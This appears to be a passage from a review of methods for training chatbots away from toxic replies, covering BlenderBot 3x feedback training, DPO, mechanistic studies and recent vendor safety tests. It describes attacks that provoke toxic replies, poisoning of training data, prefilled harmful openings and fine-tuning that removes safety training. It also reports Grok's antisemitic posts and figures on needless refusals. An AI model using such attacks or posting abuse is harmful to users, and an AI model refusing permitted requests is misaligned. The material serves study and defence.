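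### Training on the feedback

Xu and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict whether people would call a message good or bad. Trained on 94,428 clicks, it agreed with the workers' verdicts on 80.7% of the test messages. Filtering out unreliable users with one of Ju and colleagues' methods raised this to 82.0%, so the filter helped much less on real feedback than in the simulation. Training on paid workers' verdicts instead of clicks worked much better, reaching 88.8% with only about a quarter as many labels. Combining those verdicts with the filtered clicks gave 89.2%.

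They then used a version of this classifier to label the chatbot's past replies, most of which had no feedback. They used the good replies for ordinary likelihood training and the bad ones as negative examples for Adolphs and colleagues' CRINGE loss. The table compares ways of adding the public conversations to the 3-billion-parameter model's training. The second column shows the share of new replies that the classifier labels good. Members of the laboratory supplied the reference replies for generation F1.

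| Added from the public conversations | Classified as good | Generation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 0.165 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 0.153 |
| All the chatbot's replies | 84.2% | 0.166 |
| Replies that users marked good or bad | 85.1% | 0.152 |
| Replies classified as good | 90.3% | 0.166 |
| Replies classified as good or bad | 90.4% | 0.175 |
| The same, two rounds | 94.5% | 0.178 |

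Imitating the users made the chatbot worse, as one would expect from their messages. Using the clicks directly helped little on the first measure and lowered F1. The classifier's labels worked much better, but nearly all of the gain in the second column came from the good replies. The negative examples added only 0.1 points there, though they also raised F1 from 0.166 to 0.175. In the second round, the model trained on its own newly labelled replies. The paper's table gives 94.5% for this round, but its text gives 90.4%. The second column is biased because the classifier that scored the replies also labelled the training data. F1 doesn't have this bias, and it also improved with the negative examples.

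Safety needed separate training. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tested replies in conversations of increasing hostility. The table shows results for the most hostile group, as rated by a safety classifier. Each row from the third on shows the second row's model with something added.

| Training of the 3B model | Safe replies, most hostile contexts | Classified as good | Generation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
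| BlenderBot 3 | 64.2% | 83.3% | 0.165 |
| Good and bad replies | 59.8% | 90.4% | 0.175 |
| + penalty on unsafe replies | 64.8% | 71.3% | 0.123 |
| + one stock reply | 99.4% | 39.7% | 0.138 |
| + varied stock replies | 99.4% | 87.7% | 0.156 |
| + varied stock replies, penalised in safe contexts | 99.6% | 90.4% | 0.172 |
| + the same, and penalty on unsafe replies | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.174 |

General feedback did not make the chatbot safer under provocation. Penalising unsafe replies barely helped and often made it incoherent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, since the penalty only teaches it what to avoid.

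Baked-in safety supplied the missing examples. When trained on a single stock reply, the model changed the subject far too often, as the 2020 models had done. Stock replies that mentioned something from the user's last message reduced the problem. The most useful negative examples paired safe messages with stock replies, which taught the model when not to change the subject.

The safety figures above 99% call for some caution, because the classifier that scored the results also picked out the unsafe replies for training, and it will nearly always rate a stock reply as safe. Xu and colleagues do not report how often these models changed the subject, or any human evaluation of their replies.

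### BlenderBot 3x and BlenderBot 3 compared

Xu and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x on good and bad replies in three rounds. They left out positive examples from users who had also written unsafe messages. In describing this training, they don't mention the stock replies that had made the small model safe.

Paid workers judged each model's replies in 213 public conversations, chosen at random from those Xu and colleagues had not used to train the good-or-bad classifier. The workers rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good. This share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% with successive rounds of training, while the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Members of the public also liked the new model's replies more often (3.47% against 2.12%) and disliked them slightly less often (1.40% against 1.63%). People rated each model separately, not side by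 side.

The evidence about provocation is much weaker. Xu and colleagues say that BlenderBot 3x gives safer replies in challenging situations, but all 213 conversations had safe contexts. On the website, users flagged 0.07% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for BlenderBot 3. These figures come from only 957 conversations in total. If those were as long as the earlier ones, users flagged about a dozen replies across both models, too few to establish a difference. Only the small models showed large gains under provocation.

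Both chatbots on the website also had an updated safety classifier, trained partly on the public conversations. On unsafe messages from those conversations, its F1 score (which combines the share it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct) rose from 51 to 98. The old classifier had already screened these conversations, so any unsafe replies left in them were ones it had missed. The updated classifier's score stayed at 80 on BAD and fell from 86 to 79 on another set of deliberately difficult messages. Training on real conversations helped with that audience but did not make the classifier better at handling hostile messages in general.

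Xu and colleagues say their models are still far from perfect and doubt that the amount of hostility would be the same elsewhere. Users recruited through advertisements before the launch were much less hostile. After press and social media coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics or to Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Most users behaved well in an earlier role-playing game that gave players points for staying in character. The design of a website may therefore affect feedback quality as much as any filter does.

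### Independent tests of chatbots and defences

Researchers outside Meta had also tested earlier chatbots. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent a 90-million-parameter BlenderBot a million comments from 4chan's politics board. Perspective API rated about 8% of the replies toxic. The rate was about 11% after toxic comments and about 7% after comments the API rated harmless. Because most of the comments were harmless, more than half of the toxic replies came after harmless comments, and screening only the user's messages would miss them.

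The researchers then trained a language model to write harmless-looking messages that tend to draw toxic replies. Up to about 11% of the messages drew such replies from a larger BlenderBot and from DialoGPT, neither of which had been used to develop the attack. These rates are approximate because they rely on Perspective API to identify toxic replies. When three of the researchers checked its labels, they judged only 53% of the replies it had flagged to be toxic, and it had missed 36% of the replies they considered toxic.

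None of the three defences that Si and colleagues tried stopped the attack completely. A safety classifier worked best and cut the success rate against the larger BlenderBot from about 10% to about 1%, though nearly 4% of the messages still worked against DialoGPT. The success rate was still 3% to 6% after fine-tuning on SaFeRDialogues, and 3% to 4% after replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. Si and colleagues say the classifier makes the chatbot considerably less useful, because users get no proper answer to harmless messages, but they give no figure for this.

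Chatbots are harder to defend in longer conversations. *Why So Toxic?* tested only single messages and replies. In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2023), an attacker that could use several turns drew toxic replies in up to 67% of cases, and neither of the two defences tested was effective.

When a chatbot keeps learning from its users, an attacker can also try to change the model itself. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who slip toxic conversations into such a chatbot's training data. They found that attackers can significantly weaken several existing defences by adapting to them. Tay learned while it was talking, but Meta collected BlenderBot 3's conversations first and trained on them in large batches, which left time for filtering. Shuster and colleagues said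 that nobody should deploy a model trained on such data before studying its safety, because no method would detect every hostile user.

*Optimus* (2025) proposes a defence against this problem during fine-tuning. It tests the defence on BlenderBot by mixing a chosen percentage of toxic exchanges, some of them from BAD, into otherwise friendly training conversations.

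## Rejected replies in preference training, 2023 to 2026

BlenderBot 3x learned from replies that users or a classifier had labelled good or bad one at a time. Many later chatbots learned instead from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same message. The preferred reply becomes a positive example for that message and the rejected reply a negative one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than good replies written by experts.

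### From comparisons to a training loss

The established way to use comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on good examples with likelihood training.
2. Sample two replies to each message, ask people which is better, and train a separate reward model to give each reply y to a message x a score r(x, y). If the preferred reply is y₊ and the rejected one y₋, the reward model should make σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) as large as possible, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 1 and −1, for example, amount to a prediction that 88% of people would prefer the first reply.
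3. Let the chatbot write replies of its own, and raise the probability of those that score well.

In RLHF, a rejected reply affects the chatbot only through the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot on the rejected reply itself. They start from the objective of the third step,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p, p₀)

where p is the chatbot being trained, p₀ is the model from step 1, and KL is a measure of how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart. The constant β sets the price of moving. The best possible p for a given reward has a known form:

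p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both replies to a message, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

L = −log σ(β log [p(y₊ | x)/p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [p(y₋ | x)/p₀(y₋ | x)])

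The loss falls whenever the preferred reply gains on the rejected one, relative to where both started. (Without the preferred reply, the formula reduces to the loss that Zhang and colleagues later proposed for unlearning, apart from a constant factor.)

### The weight on the rejected reply

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply, log p(y₊ | x), and lowers that of the rejected reply, log p(y₋ | x). Lowering the rejected reply's log-probability is the same update that He and Glass used when they reversed the sign of the likelihood loss. Its gradient is largest for improbable words, whereas the gradient of the unlikelihood loss is largest for probable ones.

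In this example, the flagged reply is again "you are an idiot", whose words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the preferred reply is "you are being unfair". The table shows how strongly each method lowers the score of each word at the start of training. The DPO column omits the constant β, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Word | Probability | Unlikelihood | DPO |
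|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| are | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| an | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| idiot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Both replies begin "you are", so the upward and downward steps on these words cancel exactly, and DPO needs no list of exempted common words. At the third word, DPO lowers the score of "an", raises that of "being" by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. It lowers the score of the insult itself by almost the largest possible step, although the model rarely uses it.

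Strong pushes on improbable words are also what makes the reversed sign dangerous. DPO keeps them in check with a weight for each pair. Let g be the factor by which the preferred reply has gained on the rejected one since training began. Both halves of the step then have the weight

w = β / (1 + g^β)

At the start, g is 1 and w is β/2. With β at 0.1, the default in the paper, the weight halves when g reaches 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. For a rejected reply of 20 tokens, this only requires each token's probability to fall to about 58% of its earlier value. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the weight halves when g reaches 9. If the model moves the wrong way, so that g falls below 1, the weight rises.

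Both DPO and the unlikelihood loss make smaller updates as the model learns a pair. The unlikelihood update for a token depends only on the token's current probability, whereas the DPO weight depends on how far training has moved the probabilities of the two whole replies apart. DPO therefore still pushes substantially against an insult that was improbable to begin with.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without the weight, to maximise log p(y₊ | x) and minimise log p(y₋ | x). When summarising Reddit posts, it produced long strings of the word "when". They call this baseline "Unlikelihood" and cite Welleck and colleagues, but it doesn't use the unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), so its failure is further evidence against simply reversing the sign of the log-likelihood, not against the unlikelihood loss.

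### What a pair adds

For a given message, a preference pair teaches a chatbot both what to avoid, as negative training does, and what to say instead of an offensive reply, as baked-in safety does. The preferred reply can fit what the user said, unlike a stock change of subject. The CRINGE loss and Click had already contrasted bad text with something better, but they relied on tokens or replies sampled from the model, whereas a DPO dataset can contain any two replies that someone has compared.

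Training on a preferred and a rejected reply doesn't guarantee that the model will give the preferred one. The loss depends only on how much the probability of one reply changes relative to the other. If the preferred reply becomes half as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the ratio of those changes, g, is 50 and the loss falls, but the lost probability goes to replies that nobody compared. The labels are also relative, so if both replies to a hateful message agree with it, the person comparing them can only pick the milder one, and training then uses that reply as a good example.

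Rafailov and colleagues included a comparison that most of the earlier experiments lacked, a model trained only on the preferred examples. Its summaries were not significantly better than those of the model from step 1. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 57% for the standard form of RLHF. The rejected summaries therefore seem to have contributed most of the gain.

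This paper is less clear on whether the same holds for offensive replies. Its dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make an assistant helpful and harmless. DPO improved on the preferred replies in the test set, but GPT-4, which judged the comparison, was asked only which reply was more helpful. The experiment did not measure toxicity, and people checked GPT-4's judgments only on summaries.

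### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO on toxicity and then looked for what had changed in the network. They prompted GPT-2 medium with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text was a continuation pushed towards toxicity with PPLM, the 2019 steering method. They made 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 of them.

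On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3, and word overlap with the real continuations stayed the same. The preferred texts were GPT-2's own, so the model had nothing new to learn from them about what to say. The pairs worked mainly as negative training, with the ordinary text keeping the model close to its original behavior.

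To find where the toxicity came from, Lee and colleagues looked at the feed-forward block in each layer of the network. Such a block consists of thousands of neurons. If x is the network's internal state at some point in the text, the block adds

Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

to it. The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i becomes active, the value vector vᵢ determines what it adds, and f is a fixed function. Some value vectors make particular words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the internal state, which it did with 94% accuracy, and picked out the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in its direction. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. Simply subtracting the classifier's direction from the final state while GPT-2 was writing lowered toxicity to 0.245, almost as far as DPO did and at a similar cost in perplexity.

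DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors or any other part of the network, but the toxic vectors became less active. Lee and colleagues attribute this to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shift the internal state away from the regions where the toxic neurons switch on. They write that the capabilities from pretraining are "not removed, but rather bypassed".

The researchers then multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity did not change. This confirms that the model still had the means of producing toxic text. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned to bypass them, because multiplying those vectors by ten might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, and the researchers did not test the same change on GPT-2 without preference training.

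A later paper co-authored by Andrew Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), disputes part of this explanation. The researchers tested how much of the improvement comes from reduced activity in toxic neurons. In each pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average post-DPO activity and measured toxicity again with the classifier Detoxify. The third column of the table gives the results for the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, and the fifth gives them for every neuron whose contribution to toxicity DPO had reduced.

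| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | All helpful neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network, which make neurons that point towards toxicity slightly less active and neurons that point away from it slightly more active. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted in ways that reduce toxicity and the others shifted in ways that increase it, so the overall drop is the difference between two large opposing sums.

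The fifth column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose those neurons for having been moved away from toxicity by DPO. They also make up more than half of the total, so changing them was bound to reproduce much of the effect. In a better test of the explanation, which didn't use the trained model, Yang and colleagues adjusted 55% of the neurons by 1% each, using the classifier to choose the direction. Toxicity was the same as with DPO on Llama and lower on the other three models, but word overlap fell on all four, from 0.225 to 0.196 on Llama.

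The two papers can be reconciled, because amplifying seven neurons can be enough to make a model toxic even if suppressing them explains little of why DPO made it less toxic. Both find that DPO barely alters the network's parameters and erases nothing. Yang and colleagues infer that harmful abilities are only thinly masked, and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. That seems plausible, but their experiments measure how toxicity falls, not how easily it returns. The results also come from training on one narrow kind of pair, whereas a commercial chatbot goes through several kinds of training on far more varied examples.

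### Refusals that depend on their first words

Safety training can also be fragile because it may mainly change the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had only been pretrained. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

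These openings alone prevent most harmful answers, even in base models. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal and had it complete them, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained only on ordinary text already tends to continue a refusal consistently, because people who decline a request don't usually go on to fulfil it.

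Qi and colleagues then measured, token by token, how differently the base and chat models would continue harmful answers. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once past its usual opening, then, the chat model continues much as the base model would. When a reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the chance that a chat model would give a harmful answer rose from near zero to more than 50%.

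Later fine-tuning can remove the openings just as easily. During fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens produced the largest loss and so changed the model most. Six training steps raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Baked-in safety had been similarly easy to lose in later fine-tuning.

The change is so shallow because of the training data. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF the chatbot learns from its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. DPO allows a similar shortcut. It applies one weight to each pair of replies, so once the model has made the first words of the rejected reply improbable enough, training only weakly lowers the probability of the rest.

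Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This often made the model more robust against several common kinds of attack. They also limited how far later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens, which helped the safety training last.

It is uncertain how far this applies to insults and to agreement with hateful remarks, because the tests used requests for harmful help, where a refusal is the natural reply. A chatbot that agrees with a hateful remark often does so in its first two words, so changing the opening might be enough to prevent that. But an insult can appear anywhere in a reply that otherwise looks friendly, and no standard opening rules it out.

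### Grok in July 2025

A chatbot can also become abusive when its developer changes its instructions but not its parameters. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, named Adolf Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and embraced the name "MechaHitler" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Some of the posts included Nazi references that no user had asked for (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

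xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update had brought back a set of discarded instructions on how Grok should treat users' posts. xAI says it ran experiments to find the lines at fault. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. In xAI's account, these lines made Grok go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

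The update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. Around then, according to Czopek, the Grok account began to call its earlier posts an error. The timing fits xAI's explanation, but nobody outside the company has been able to repeat its experiments. xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI's list of the lines at fault doesn't include that instruction.

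xAI also said, as The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes it, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk's own comments fit badly with this. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from posts on X and that a single sentence in the instructions can change a chatbot's behaviour fundamentally.

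Both explanations can be right. The posts probably began because of the instructions, since they started and stopped with the update. But none of the lines xAI lists mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content must have come from the threads, the training data or both. The model's training also failed to stop it from following the instructions that far. Unlike Tay, Grok only had to read users' posts and match their tone. BlenderBot had a similar habit of agreeing with users, but Grok did so at its developer's request.

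The Grok incident doesn't show whether training on rejected replies works, because xAI did not say in its statement which negative examples, if any, Grok had been trained on. It does show that a model that behaves well under one set of instructions may not do so under another. Screening each post before publication would not have depended on the instructions, and during the incident the Grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

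### Toxic replies and needless refusals in current chatbots

Developers now publish safety tests with each major model, but these are hard to compare with the BlenderBot figures. Most count all harmful replies together, from hate speech to help with weapons, and use prompts chosen to be difficult, so they give little information about how often a chatbot insults someone in an ordinary conversation.

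Anthropic's tests give the clearest numbers. They measure the harmless response rate, which is the share of requests breaking the company's rules that get an acceptable reply. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. For its successor, Opus 4.5, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes 99.78%, or about one failure in 450 harmful requests, and calls the test saturated.

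More of the commentary is about needless refusals. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are low, but Opus 4.5 refused more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5. Most of the refused requests were about chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking, so the refusals had little to do with insults.

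Progress has been uneven since then. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A separate classifier can also block harmless messages, which a test of the model alone would miss. Claude Fable 5.1's classifier blocks fewer harmless messages than Fable 5's did at launch, but it still triggers more readily than Opus 5's.

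OpenAI has made its safety tests harder because earlier ones had become too easy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations based on real ones in which existing models had not yet replied well, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better across the tests. It handled harmful requests more safely and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. It did slightly worse on hateful requests that combined text and images, but the difference could be due to chance.

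For hostile conversations of several turns, OpenAI uses automated attackers that read each reply and change their approach. The model succeeds only if it withstands every one of n attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance q of working, the success rate would be

(1 − q)ⁿ

so a model that fails 1% of the time would withstand 100 attempts only 37% of the time. This is a much stricter standard than BlenderBot's OK rate. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But the attackers were seeking harmful assistance, and a user who wants to goad a chatbot into an insult may go about it differently.

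In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6, though it tended to raise concerns earlier in the conversation about the purpose of a request.

The companies ran all of these tests themselves, and none of the tests isolates the effect of rejected replies. OpenAI attributes Astra's robustness partly to training against automated attackers. Although Astra is its most robust model, OpenAI still protects the public version with classifiers, the kind of screen that Xu and colleagues recommended in 2020. It ran the main safety tests without them.
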